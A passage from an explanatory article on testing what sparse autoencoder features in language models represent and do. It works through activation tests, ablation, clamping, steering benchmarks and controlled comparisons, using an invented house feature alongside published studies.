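The SAEs separated different meanings of a word better from about the sixth of GPT-2's 12 layers onwards. A house feature from an early layer is therefore more likely than one from a later layer to respond to the word "house" rather than to dwellings. Some features respond to a word regardless of its meaning even in models built to represent the meaning of whole sentences. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes one that is active for the football club Ajax, the warship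 HMS Ajax and the Ajax of Greek myth.

### From a misspelt variable to errors in code

Templeton and colleagues narrowed down the meaning of a real feature in Claude 3 Sonnet in much the same way. They gave the model a short Python function for adding two numbers, with one variable misspelt as "rihgt". The feature was active almost continuously from the misspelling onwards. It could have been a feature for Python, for typos, for typos in code or for errors in code, so they tried other texts.

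| Text | Feature active? | Explanation this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Similar bugs in C and Scheme, two other programming languages | yes | Python |
| Typos in English prose | no | typos of any kind |
| Division by zero, or invalid input to a function | yes | typos in code |

Only one of the four explanations, that the feature represents errors in code, fits every result. But the evidence is a few hand-picked examples, and Templeton and colleagues say they have not shown that the feature covers every kind of error. They suspect that many other features represent particular kinds of error.

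These tests don't rule out that words about failure may contribute to the feature's activity, since some of its strongest examples contain names such as "thisFunctionCrashes" and "notAValidPythonModule". Such words can't be the whole explanation, because "rihgt" doesn't contain one. A function that has an alarming name but runs correctly would be a good hard negative.

The same study tested another feature by keeping the word fixed and changing only what it referred to. The feature was active on the function name "bar" when the code defined "bar" as addition, but not when the code defined it as multiplication. It was also active when "bar" did no arithmetic itself but called another function that added. The name was the same each time, so the feature must have depended on the definition.

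### Other languages, scripts and pictures

Translation can help test whether a feature responds to a thing or to the word for it, because only the word changes. Templeton and colleagues tested the Golden Gate Bridge feature on Wikipedia sentences in languages including Russian, Greek, Korean and Vietnamese. They removed any English in brackets, because the feature could otherwise have been responding to the English name.

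The Russian sentence is better evidence than the Greek one because it translates the words "golden gate", while the Greek one spells out their English sounds in Greek letters. A feature for the name could therefore also be active on the Greek sentence. All the sentences name the bridge in some form, so none of them is like the description of a home in the table above. Images of the bridge come closer to that test, and the feature was active on them too, even though the researchers had trained the SAE only on text.

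Translating a word often changes its script too. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend transliteration as a control, because some features depend on the script. Serbian is convenient for this because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A dwelling feature should be active on both "kuća" and "кућа", the two spellings of the Serbian word for "house".

In October 2025, Anthropic researchers reported features that also respond to the same concept in different formats. One feature in Claude Haiku 3.5 was active on descriptions of eyes in several languages, on the eyes of a face made from keyboard characters, and on the eyes of a face in SVG, a format that describes a picture in code as circles, lines and other shapes. The researchers had removed all comments from the code, so no word identified the face or its parts.

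The feature needed context. An "@" alone did not activate it, but an "@" below lines that looked like the top of a head did. When the researchers moved the eyes above the rest of the face, they no longer activated the feature, because the model reached them before any sign of a face. The equivalent for a house would be a triangle in SVG code. A house feature should be active on the triangle when it follows a square with a door and windows, but not when it is alone.

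These features were also active on the wrong parts of a drawing of a dog. The eye feature was active on the ears and nose, and when the researchers moved the lines for the mouth away from the eyes, a mouth feature was most active on the dog's red collar. The researchers describe the work as preliminary. Still, a feature that responded only to the word "eye" would not be active on code that doesn't contain the word.

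### Testing "reasoning" features

Reasoning is harder to test for than houses because it has no clear boundary and often comes with its own vocabulary. Worked solutions to problems are full of words like "wait", "let" and "therefore", so a feature that is active on them could be responding to the reasoning or only to the words. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tried to find out which. They set three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature:

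1. It is reliably active on text that contains reasoning and much less active on other text.
2. It is not active on other text just because that text contains phrases that are common in reasoning.
3. It stays active when someone rewords the reasoning without changing the logic.

To find candidates, they took 1,000 texts with reasoning and 1,000 ordinary texts, mostly from the web, and cut each to 64 tokens. They recorded each feature's highest strength in each text and compared the two groups with a measure called Cohen's d:

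$$d = \frac{\text{mean with reasoning} - \text{mean without}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

The pooled standard deviation is the typical spread within a group. To take invented numbers, if a house feature had a mean of 6 on texts about houses and 2 on other texts, with a spread of 5, d would be 0.8. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Ma and colleagues kept the 100 features with the highest d for each combination of model, layer and collection of texts. In the main experiments, these features had an average d between 0.68 and 1.04, so they met the first criterion quite well.

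For the second criterion, the researchers took three of the tokens that activated each feature most strongly and inserted them into ordinary passages of 64 tokens. They also tried short phrases and different positions, for a total of eight methods, and kept the result from the method with the largest effect.

In the 14 main configurations, the inserted words increased the activity of 45% to 90% of the candidates. Ma and colleagues mistakenly give this range for all 22 configurations, which include other models and other ways of choosing candidates. The range for all 22 is 43% to 96%.

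These percentages include every feature with a d of at least 0.2, which is far less than a switch from inactive to active. At that threshold, if the strengths followed a normal distribution, a passage with the inserted words would have the higher strength in about 56% of random pairs, compared with 50% if the words had no effect. Large effects were less common, occurring for 23% to 66% of candidates in the main configurations and for at most 8% in the two Gemma 2 models.

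In one configuration, inserting the words raised the median strength from 26 on ordinary text to 69, about a third of the way to the 144 measured on reasoning text. The mean rose from 417 to 550, nearly reaching the 558 measured on reasoning text, but a few features with very high strengths probably dominate the means.

### Counterexamples written by a language model

Ma and colleagues tested the third criterion on up to 20 features per configuration that the inserted words had barely affected. Google's Gemini 3 Pro proposed an explanation for each feature based on the texts that activated it. It then wrote ordinary texts that should activate the feature if the explanation was right, and reworded the reasoning texts to try to stop them from activating it.

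An ordinary text counted as a counterexample if the feature reached more than half its highest strength on the reasoning texts. A reworded text counted if the feature stayed below 5% of that strength. The search ended after three counterexamples of each kind or after ten rounds.

One feature was active on text in which someone plans aloud in the first person, with phrases like "I need to figure out". It was strongly active on instructions for assembling a bookshelf. It was inactive on a reworded solution to a problem about sharing 17 candies between two children, although the arithmetic was the same. None of the 248 features tested in the main configurations, or the 126 tested in the others, qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

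Some of the counterexamples are debatable. The bookshelf text includes working out which board goes at the bottom, and many people would call that reasoning. The search also shows that errors exist, but not how common they are. With up to 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample, a language model could probably find three descriptions of cottages that a house feature misses, even if the feature was active on 90% of such descriptions. Running the same search on a feature for something concrete would help show whether any feature can pass it.

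Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by this kind of comparison. A model could still represent reasoning across many features, or a feature could respond partly to the reasoning and partly to the words.

### Why sparsity might favour the word

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why an SAE might learn "wait" more easily than reasoning. They write the activation vector of a reasoning text as

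$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of a cue such as "wait", which is the same in every reasoning text. The vector $g$ represents everything that varies between reasoning texts and is spread at random over $m$ other directions. The numbers $a$ and $b$ set the sizes of the two parts.

They assume that the SAE already has all the correct directions, at right angles to one another, and only has to determine the strengths. With the sparsity penalty described earlier, the best choice is to set any strength of size less than $\lambda/2$ to zero and reduce the size of the others by $\lambda/2$.

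Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, so each strength is reduced by 0.25. The cue falls from 1 to 0.75. The varied part is initially about as large as the cue, but each of its directions has a typical strength of $1/\sqrt{m}$. With 4 directions that is 0.5, and about 42% of the varied part's squared length remains. With 100 directions it is 0.1, so most strengths are reduced to zero and only about 0.2% of the squared length remains. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for Top-k SAEs, which keep only the $k$ largest strengths and so drop many of the small ones.

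This deliberately simple model is meant to motivate the experiments, not to describe how SAEs train. It applies to houses only if the representation of the dwelling varies from text to text. If a language model represented dwellings only through many separate details, such as a thatched roof in one text and a lift in another, the word "house" would be the stable cue and the SAE might lose the details. But the language model may also have a single direction that is present whenever the text is about a dwelling. That direction would be as stable as the word, so the penalty would not push the SAE to drop it. The Golden Gate Bridge and eye features suggest that language models have such directions for at least some concrete things.

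The insertion test also works differently for houses than for reasoning. Adding "cottage" to an article about tax puts a dwelling in the text, so a dwelling feature should then be active, whereas adding "wait" to a recipe doesn't turn it into reasoning. A fair version would insert "house" in another sense, as in "house music". The figure of 45% to 90% is therefore a poor guide to how many house features respond only to the word. A house feature is probably most likely to fail on descriptions that never name the dwelling, because they have no word in common.

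Newer work suggests that part of the problem is training SAEs on one token at a time. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the average activation vector of a passage of 32 to 512 tokens in *Beyond Token Scale*. They looked for features that detect backtracking, as when someone finds a route blocked and returns to try another. After they removed cue words such as "wait", the best feature from one of these SAEs still detected 66% of the passages, while features from two ordinary SAEs detected less than 5%. This is evidence that a single feature can detect one kind of reasoning without its usual vocabulary.

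Wang and colleagues also checked 1,000 random features from each SAE. A feature passed only if at least six of its ten strong examples shared a meaning that no simple rule about wording could explain. In the SAE trained on averages, 34.8% of the features passed, compared with 17.2% in an ordinary one. An SAE trained on averages might do better on descriptions of a home that never name it. But it gives each feature only one strength for the whole passage, so it can't show whether the feature responded to the house or the garden.

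### Strong examples from a single collection

A feature's strongest examples also depend on which texts the researcher searches. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed this with BERT, an earlier language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated one of BERT's neurons were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the strongest sentences began with dates and described events, such as an air battle in 1940. In novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

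Each collection on its own would have suggested a clear label, but across four collections the researchers found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron. They had judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set held a direction's strongest examples or a random selection. Both judges found a pattern in 80% of the sets of strongest examples for neurons and in only 14% of the sets of random sentences. They also found one in 82% of the sets of strongest examples for randomly chosen directions, so a clear pattern in the strongest examples does not show that a direction is special.

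Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the activation space, and similar sentences are close together within that region, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to resemble one another. The judges may also have seen patterns that weren't there, since some reported far more patterns than others.

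A house feature could be just as misleading. In property listings, its strongest examples might all be about sales, in parliamentary records about the House, and in novels about families at dinner. SAE features are inactive on most text, so they may be less prone to this than BERT's neurons, but the choice of texts still matters. When Ma and colleagues selected 100 candidate features using mathematics problems and another 100 using general questions, the two lists for the same layer of a Gemma 3 model had only 11 to 32 features in common. Searching for a house feature in property listings could also turn up a different one than searching in novels.

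## What happens when the feature is switched off or turned up?

A feature can pass every test of what activates it and still have no influence on what the model writes. To find out whether the model uses the feature, a researcher has to change its strength while the model runs and see what happens to the output.

### The arithmetic of an intervention

Let $h$ be the activation vector for one token at one layer, $d$ the feature's direction and $f$ its current strength. To give the feature a chosen strength $c$, the researcher replaces $h$ with

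$$h' = h + (c - f)\,d$$

and lets the later layers run on the result. Ablation sets $c$ to zero, which removes everything the feature contributed. Clamping holds $c$ at some other value, which may be far above anything the feature normally reaches. It may also be negative, although the encoder never produces a negative strength.

In the invented vector from earlier, (3.2, 2.4, 1), the house feature has a strength of 4 and the garden feature a strength of 1. The house direction is (0.8, 0.6, 0). Ablating the house feature subtracts 4 × (0.8, 0.6, 0) and leaves (0, 0, 1), which contains only the garden feature. Clamping the house feature at 10 instead adds 6 × (0.8, 0.6, 0) to the original vector and gives (8, 6, 1).

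The formula leaves unchanged the part of the vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Templeton and colleagues do the same by splitting the vector into the SAE's reconstruction and the remaining error, changing the feature in the reconstruction, and adding the error back. If they left the error out, the output could change even if they didn't change the feature. When they steer the model, they apply the change at every token.

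### Predictions for a house feature

Ablation has no effect where the feature is inactive, so it has to be tested on texts that activate the feature. Clamping is most informative on texts where the model would otherwise be unlikely to mention houses. This table compares invented predictions for a feature for dwellings and a feature for the word "house".

| Intervention | Prompt | Feature for dwellings | Feature for the word |
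|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | "He painted the bungalow, starting with the front" | "door" becomes less likely | no change, because the feature is inactive |
| Ablation | "The hotel was short of staff for house" | "-keeping" changes little | "-keeping" becomes less likely |
| Clamping | "The thing I love most is my" | "home" and "cottage" become more likely | "house" becomes more likely, but "cottage" does not |

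Researchers also need to predict what should stay the same. After the ablation in the first row, the model should still predict a noun after "front". If predictions of all kinds get worse, the intervention has done general damage to the model and shows little about houses.

### Needed, or only sufficient?

Switching a feature off (ablation) tests whether it is necessary for some output, while turning it up (clamping) tests whether it is sufficient, so a feature can pass either test and fail the other.

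Suppose a dictionary has a house feature and a cottage feature, and both are active on the word "cottage". If the cottage feature's direction also contains the information that a cottage is a house, switching off the house feature may change nothing, because the model uses that information but doesn't need the house feature to get it. Clamping a feature may also make the model write about houses through a route it doesn't use when reading ordinary text about a house. Ablating the feature on such text would then have little effect.

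Whether the model needs a feature also depends on the prediction. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the text 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels' and measured how much each feature raised the score of "sad" relative to "happy". The two features with the largest effects when switched off were for wanting to be alone and for sadness. The most active features included one for the "be" in phrases like "want to be", which is much less useful for explaining how the model arrived at "sad".

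Ablating features one at a time takes a separate run of the model for each. Templeton and colleagues therefore also used a quicker estimate called attribution:

$$\text{attribution} = f\,(g \cdot d)$$

The gradient $g$ measures how quickly the difference between the two scores changes as each number in the activation vector changes. The estimate would be exact if the rest of the model were linear. Across this prompt and the one about Kobe Bryant, attribution had a correlation of about 0.81 with the measured effects of ablation. Activity had a correlation of only 0.12, so it accounted for about 1% of the variation in those effects. These are only two prompts, but they suggest that the most active features in a passage about a house are a poor guide to which features affect the next word.

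### Arabic script and the Golden Gate Bridge

Bricken and colleagues found an Arabic-script feature in their one-layer model, and its logit weights were highest for Arabic tokens. These weights could have overstated the feature's importance, because they might have been too small to matter, or the feature might have been active only where other features had already made those tokens very unlikely. The researchers therefore ablated the feature across whole passages and checked how the probability of each actual next token changed.

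Without the feature, the model predicted Arabic tokens less well, especially where the feature had been more active. In one passage, it predicted a full stop better. This fits the label, because the only tokens the feature made less likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts.

To test whether the feature was sufficient, Bricken and colleagues gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, which have an obvious continuation, and held the feature at its highest observed value. The model's output changed as expected from the feature's Arabic-script label. This evidence is unusually clean because the researchers used a strength that the feature reaches on its own, and the model has no later layers that could transform the effect.

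Templeton and colleagues had to turn features up further in Claude 3 Sonnet. When they clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. When they clamped a transit infrastructure feature at five times its maximum, the model advised walking across the bridge to get to a shop down the street, instead of just walking.

The same method showed that the code error feature affects the model's output. Clamping the feature to a high value on a program without bugs made the model invent an error message. When the program had a bug and the feature was clamped to a large negative value, the model predicted the output the program would have produced without the bug. With a small change to the prompt, the model also rewrote the code correctly, though this result was sensitive to the wording.

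The researchers had interpreted these features using texts that activated them, and then intervened on texts where the features were inactive. The interpretations correctly predicted the results, which is good evidence for them because they had not been written to fit those results.

### Why ten times the maximum is weak evidence about normal use

Setting a feature to ten times its maximum activation in the SAE's training texts produces an activation vector that the later layers would probably never receive in normal use. The experiment shows what those layers do with it.

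Suppose the invented house feature has a maximum of 8 and a researcher clamps it at 80. The vector (3.2, 2.4, 1) becomes (64, 48, 1), and the garden part falls from about 6% of the vector's squared length to less than 0.02%. Transformers rescale each vector to a standard size before a module processes it, so the garden part almost disappears, along with anything else the model had computed about the sentence. Claude may have called itself a bridge partly because the clamped bridge feature left little else in its activation vectors.

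Templeton and colleagues typically had to set a feature to values outside its observed range to get interesting results. They suspect that this is because they changed one feature at a time, when a feature would normally be active with several related ones. This is plausible, since a house feature would usually be active alongside features for rooms, gardens and families. At around 100 times the feature's observed maximum, the model usually broke down and wrote nonsense, such as the same token over and over.

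The Golden Gate Bridge result therefore shows that the direction can make the model write about the bridge, but not how much the feature contributes when someone mentions the bridge in passing. Ablating the feature when it is active at its natural strength tests that better.

Another option is to swap in feature values from a different text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used this approach to select features for the countries that cities are in. Their test puts feature values from a sentence about Tokyo into the model as it processes the same sentence about Paris. If the chosen features represent the country, the model should now place Paris in Japan without changing its answers about other attributes, such as the city's language. Every feature value comes from a real text, although the combination may be unusual. The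 method selected between 2,828 and 12,900 features, depending on the SAE, which is far more than one per country.

### Choosing a feature by its label

If labels described what features do, people could look up a feature for houses, turn it up and get text about houses. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested this with 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers of each model. For each concept, the steered model answered ten general instructions at 14 different strengths. The researchers used half of the instructions to choose the best strength and the other half to score it.

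Another language model graded every answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept ($C$), followed the instruction ($I$) and read as fluent text ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

Suppose someone turns up a house feature and asks for a soup recipe. An answer that is fluent (grade 2) and full of houses (grade 2) but only partly about soup (grade 1) gets an overall score of 1.5. If the answer ignores the soup completely, the overall score is 0.

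Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects a concept in text. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a text containing the concept gets a higher reading than one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
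| SAE feature chosen by how well it detects | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The difference in means is the average activation vector for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it. Steering with it worked better than steering with the SAE features, but prompting the model worked far better than either.

The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than anything else in the table. When Wu and colleagues chose SAE features by how well they detected the concept, detection improved greatly but steering did not. A house feature with excellent specificity and sensitivity may therefore be no better at making a model write about houses than one that scores only moderately on both. Steering along a single direction can work much better than this, since a direction that the researchers trained for both detection and steering scored 0.543.

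A feature can score low even when its label is correct. Turning it up may bring houses into the answer, as expected from the label, but the score falls if the answer no longer follows the instruction. Wu and colleagues also attribute some of the poor performance to Neuronpedia's labels, which tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract patterns.

Templeton and colleagues had found a result more favourable to features in a small comparison. In five of seven cases, they could steer usefully with a feature but not with a difference in means, and in the other two the methods worked about equally well. However, they had picked cases where steering with the feature already worked, and they calculated the difference from only a few examples. Wu and colleagues used 144 examples per concept, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

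### Do clearer labels go with better steering?

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models to test whether more interpretable SAEs are better for steering. They measured interpretability with automated label scores, and measured steering by applying the AxBench method to 100 features from each SAE.

Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.298. Tau is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders, so the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Tau was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active features per token and −0.22 among those with about 520, though the negative value could easily be due to chance.

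Wang and colleagues then chose features without using the labels. They turned up each feature, measured how much more or less certain the model became about the next token, and favoured the features that changed its certainty most. Average steering scores more than doubled in all three models, rising from 0.133 to 0.328 in Gemma 2 2B, for example. Some of the gain may come from trying several groups of features for each SAE and keeping the best.

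The paper also claims that the link between interpretability and steering disappears among the selected features. This claim rests on a figure of −0.069, which compares interpretability with the percentage improvement from selection, not with the final steering score. An SAE that already steered well has less room for a large percentage improvement, so the figure is weak evidence that labels are irrelevant. The study also compares whole SAEs, so it can't show whether a clearly labelled house feature steers better than a vaguely labelled one in the same SAE.

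### Coffee, coffins and tennis

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's results with published SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. They succeeded with a coffee feature at layer 18. Turning it up made the model continue "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita, and turning it down removed the mention of coffee from a sentence about a Swedish breakfast.

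A feature at layer 29 was labelled "references to coffee" but was active on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". The researchers turned it down and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model stayed on the same subject but wrote "casket" instead of "coffin".

The same test would work for a house feature. If turning it down makes the model write "residence" where it would have written "house", the feature probably represents the word "house". Turning down a feature that represents dwellings should make "house", "residence" and similar words all less likely.

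Other features had less predictable effects. Turning up a tennis feature slightly changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and turning it up further changed it to tennis. Turning up a feature labelled as about pigeons and airborne topics changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin, and turning it up further still didn't produce a pigeon.

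The tennis result may be less strange than it looks, because each output was a single sample and a small intervention can change which of several likely sports the model names. Measuring the change in the probability of "tennis" would show whether the feature had the expected effect. Ronge and colleagues present these cases as warnings and don't estimate how common they are.

### What a feature reads and what it writes

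Part of the explanation is that labels usually come from the texts that activate a feature, which depend on its encoder weights, while the feature's effect depends on its decoder direction. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, examined the two separately without running any text through the model. They compared the encoder weights with the token embeddings to see which tokens should activate a feature, and used logit weights to see which tokens it should make more likely.

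In Llama 3.1 8B, many features in the earliest layers had a clear set of input tokens, but hardly any did after the first third of the model. The share of features with a clear set of output tokens rose from almost none in the earliest layers to more than half at the last layer. A house feature from one of Llama's last layers is therefore more likely to predict the word "house" than to respond to it in the input.

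Liu and Deng also ablated features with coherent output tokens, using the text that activated each feature most strongly. The score of the feature's top token typically changed by between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for control features. This confirms that the weights can identify tokens that a feature affects. But Liu and Deng compared only the size of the change, so the result doesn't confirm that the feature makes the token more likely rather than less.

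Some features mainly affect attention, by changing which earlier tokens the next layer draws information from. A feature active on "bungalow" could help the model find that word again when it reaches "it" in a later sentence. The feature would help the model understand the text without directly making any word more likely, so its token list would look like noise.

Features can have different effects even when they activate on similar text and raise the scores of similar words. In a note from May 2026, Anthropic researchers describe two features that were active when they asked a model for the colour of grass. Both had top-activating examples about green in computer code, and both raised the scores of words for green. Inhibiting one changed the model's answer from green to red, while inhibiting the other had no effect.

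The researchers found the difference by checking which later features each one influences. The feature that had no effect was connected to features for computers' numerical colour codes. When the question was about the code for green, inhibiting this feature did change the answer, to the code for blue. Similarly, a feature for houses in property listings could be irrelevant to a question about where a family lives but matter for one about prices.

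The note also reports a small test with ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely each was to affect the answer. A score of 0 means it always put the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

| What Claude saw for each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | 0.457 |
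| Examples and top output tokens | 0.446 |
| Examples and connected later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Claude did little better than chance when it had only the examples, which are the basis for most labels. The researchers had chosen features that were hard to tell apart, so labels should generally be more accurate than this result suggests. The test also used only ten groups, and Anthropic describes the work in these notes as preliminary.

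### One feature, different effects

All of this assumes that a feature has an effect that someone could describe. Hoang and colleagues tested the assumption by removing the same feature from Gemma 2 2B in many contexts and comparing the changes in the next-token scores. In their notation, the effect of feature $j$ in context $c$ is

$$\Delta_j^{(c)} = \phi(\hat{h}_j^{(c)}) - \phi(\bar{h}^{(c)})$$

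where $\bar{h}^{(c)}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of the activation vector, $\hat{h}_j^{(c)}$ is the same reconstruction without the feature, and $\phi$ runs the rest of the model to get the scores. Both sides have the same reconstruction error, so the difference comes from the feature.

If a feature always pushed the scores the same way, these changes would all lie along one line. This was rare in all three types of SAE. The effects of features for countries often followed a simple pattern, but the pattern usually involved several directions. Features that help with operations such as copying mostly had scattered effects. In one copying task, the text repeated a sequence of random words, and the model had to supply the word that had followed the sequence the first time. A feature that helps with this should favour a different word in each text.

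The effects of a house feature should also vary somewhat from prompt to prompt. Removing it should make "roof" less likely after "The house has a red" and "house" less likely after "They moved into a new". Both effects fit a feature for dwellings, but no single list of tokens describes them. Almost any change could therefore seem to fit the label afterwards, so it helps to write down a prediction for each prompt before running the experiment.

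### Concepts that a model can report

A feature may affect the next word even if the model can't talk about the concept or use it to solve a problem. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, presents evidence that models can talk about and reason with only a small part of what they represent. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes available for speech and reasoning when it enters a workspace shared by many parts of the brain. The paper takes no position on whether models have experiences.

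The researchers looked for directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

The fraction measures how a small change at token $t$ affects the final activation vector at the same or a later token $t'$. The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts. Multiplying an activation vector by $J_\ell$ and then by the model's final matrix gives a score for every word. Unlike ordinary logit weights, these scores include the later layers' usual effect.

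The words with the highest scores often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five, they included "halfway" and "done". When the researchers suppressed this part of the model's activity, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it did poorly at more complex reasoning that it had to do internally. Most of the model's features lie outside this part. This part has its special role only in the middle layers, since the readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model and give the next word near the end.

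A house feature could therefore help the model choose "roof" after "The house has a red" without the model being able to report the feature or reason with it. A researcher could check this by describing a home without naming it and seeing whether "house" gets a high score in the middle layers. The researcher could then swap the direction for "house" with the one for "boat" and see whether the model's answers about the place change to match. The basic method only covers concepts whose names are a single token, so it would work for "house" in most models but would need an extension for "semi-detached house".

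## How do researchers rule out that another intervention would do the same?

Removing any active feature changes the activation vector, and almost any change to the vector alters the output a little. If removing the house feature lowers the probability a model gives to "roof", the reason may be that the feature represents houses, or only that the later layers received an unusual vector. To find out which, researchers also remove other things from the vector and compare the results.

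A large effect from changing a feature doesn't show what the feature represents. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) studied a model that estimates a particle's direction from flashes of light in Antarctic ice. Setting one feature to zero made the estimates worse by 11 to 15 degrees. The feature's average activity rose with brightness, but it could not be used to reliably distinguish bright events from dim ones, and increasing it also made the estimates worse. The estimates apparently depended on the feature staying near its usual value, whatever it represented.

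The size of the change to the vector is also a poor guide to its effect on the output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example in which Gemma 2 9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". They ranked features by how strongly their activity was associated with the model's output. Removing the top feature barely changed the probability. Removing the 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this changed the activation vectors only a quarter as much. They picked the example afterwards as an illustration, but their wider tests also found that removing features chosen by their estimated effect on the output had a larger effect than removing features chosen by correlation.

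### A controlled test for a house feature

The researcher first divides the texts, using one part to choose the feature and another to test it. If none of the 16,384 features in a dictionary affected predictions about houses, the one that looked best would still appear to have an effect about four standard errors above zero, because there are so many to choose from. Its expected effect on new text would be zero.

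Researchers next find a matched control, another feature from the same dictionary that is about as active on the same house passages but has a different label. They remove each feature in turn and measure the rise in loss (the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token), both where the next token depends on the dwelling and where it doesn't. They also use a positive control, an intervention that should certainly work, to check whether the test can detect an effect at all. The numbers in this table are invented.

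| What the researcher removes | Rise in loss, dwelling tokens | Rise in loss, other tokens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| House feature | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Past-tense feature (matched control) | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| The direction that most affects "roof" and "door" (positive control) | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.77 |

A rise of 0.30 means the probability of the right token fell by about a quarter. If the past-tense feature had also produced a difference of 0.28, the result would not show an effect specific to the house feature. A failure by the house feature would be very weak evidence against it if the positive control had produced only 0.01.

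### Features that predict a particular word

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) applied a test like this to 600 features from two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. It used a single next token as the "concept" for each feature and chose that token by enrichment, which is how many times more common the token is right after the feature activates than in the text overall. If "roof" follows 1% of the tokens that activate a house feature but only 0.01% of all tokens, its enrichment is 100.

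Enrichment can be misleading for rare words. If "thatch" occurs three times and the feature is active before all three, the score depends only on how rarely the feature is active, so three lucky matches can beat a hundred good ones. The researchers therefore required at least 60 occurrences. They took the 150 most enriched features from each of four dictionaries, removed each feature's contribution on separate text, and calculated

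$$S = \frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\text{other}}}{\text{standard error of the difference}}$$

where $\Delta L_C$ is the rise in loss on the concept's token and $\Delta L_{\text{other}}$ is the rise elsewhere. A feature passed if $S$ was above 1.96 and $\Delta L_C$ was positive. Each feature had three controls of similar activity from the same dictionary, and the controls counted as passing only if most of the three did.

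| Model and layer | Features tested | Features that passed | Controls that passed | Positive controls detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 93 | 24% | 0% | 79% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 111 | 54% | 0% | 100% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 99 | 42% | 2% | 7% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 102 | 58% | 0% | 55% |
| All | 405 | 45% | 0.5% | |

The gap between 45% and 0.5% is far too large to be chance, so enrichment helps predict a feature's effect, but more than half of these strongly enriched features failed.

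The control features were a weaker test than they seem. The researchers matched them on overall activity, but not on activity at the places where the concept's token was about to appear. Many were probably inactive there, so removing them had no effect. The result shows that a typical feature from the dictionary would not have the same effect, but another feature active in the same places might.

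The positive control was the direction that most affected the concept's token, as estimated from the model's gradients. It worked well in Pythia-160M, where the test detected it 90% of the time and 40% of the enriched features passed. In layer 8 of Pythia-410M, removing this direction usually harmed other predictions more than the concept's. Since 42% of the ordinary features passed there, the problem was probably the control rather than the test. The 90% figure also somewhat overstates how well the control worked, because the researchers used the same score to decide in which models the control was valid.

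Another 195 of the 600 features dropped out, nearly all because their token was too rare in the test text. For 118 of them, the token was "send" from the name "Townsend", which appeared 140 times in one article and never in the test text. Similarly, a biography of someone called House could produce dozens of apparent house features. If all the dropouts count as failures, the pass rate is 31%.

The researchers wrote down their plan before the first run, which gave 46% against 7%. They then changed several parts of the method, including the definition of a concept, so the final figures do not test the original plan, although both versions gave results in the same direction. They also tried turning features up where they were normally inactive. In this second test, which had no matched controls, 65% passed, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests.

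### Features for single words

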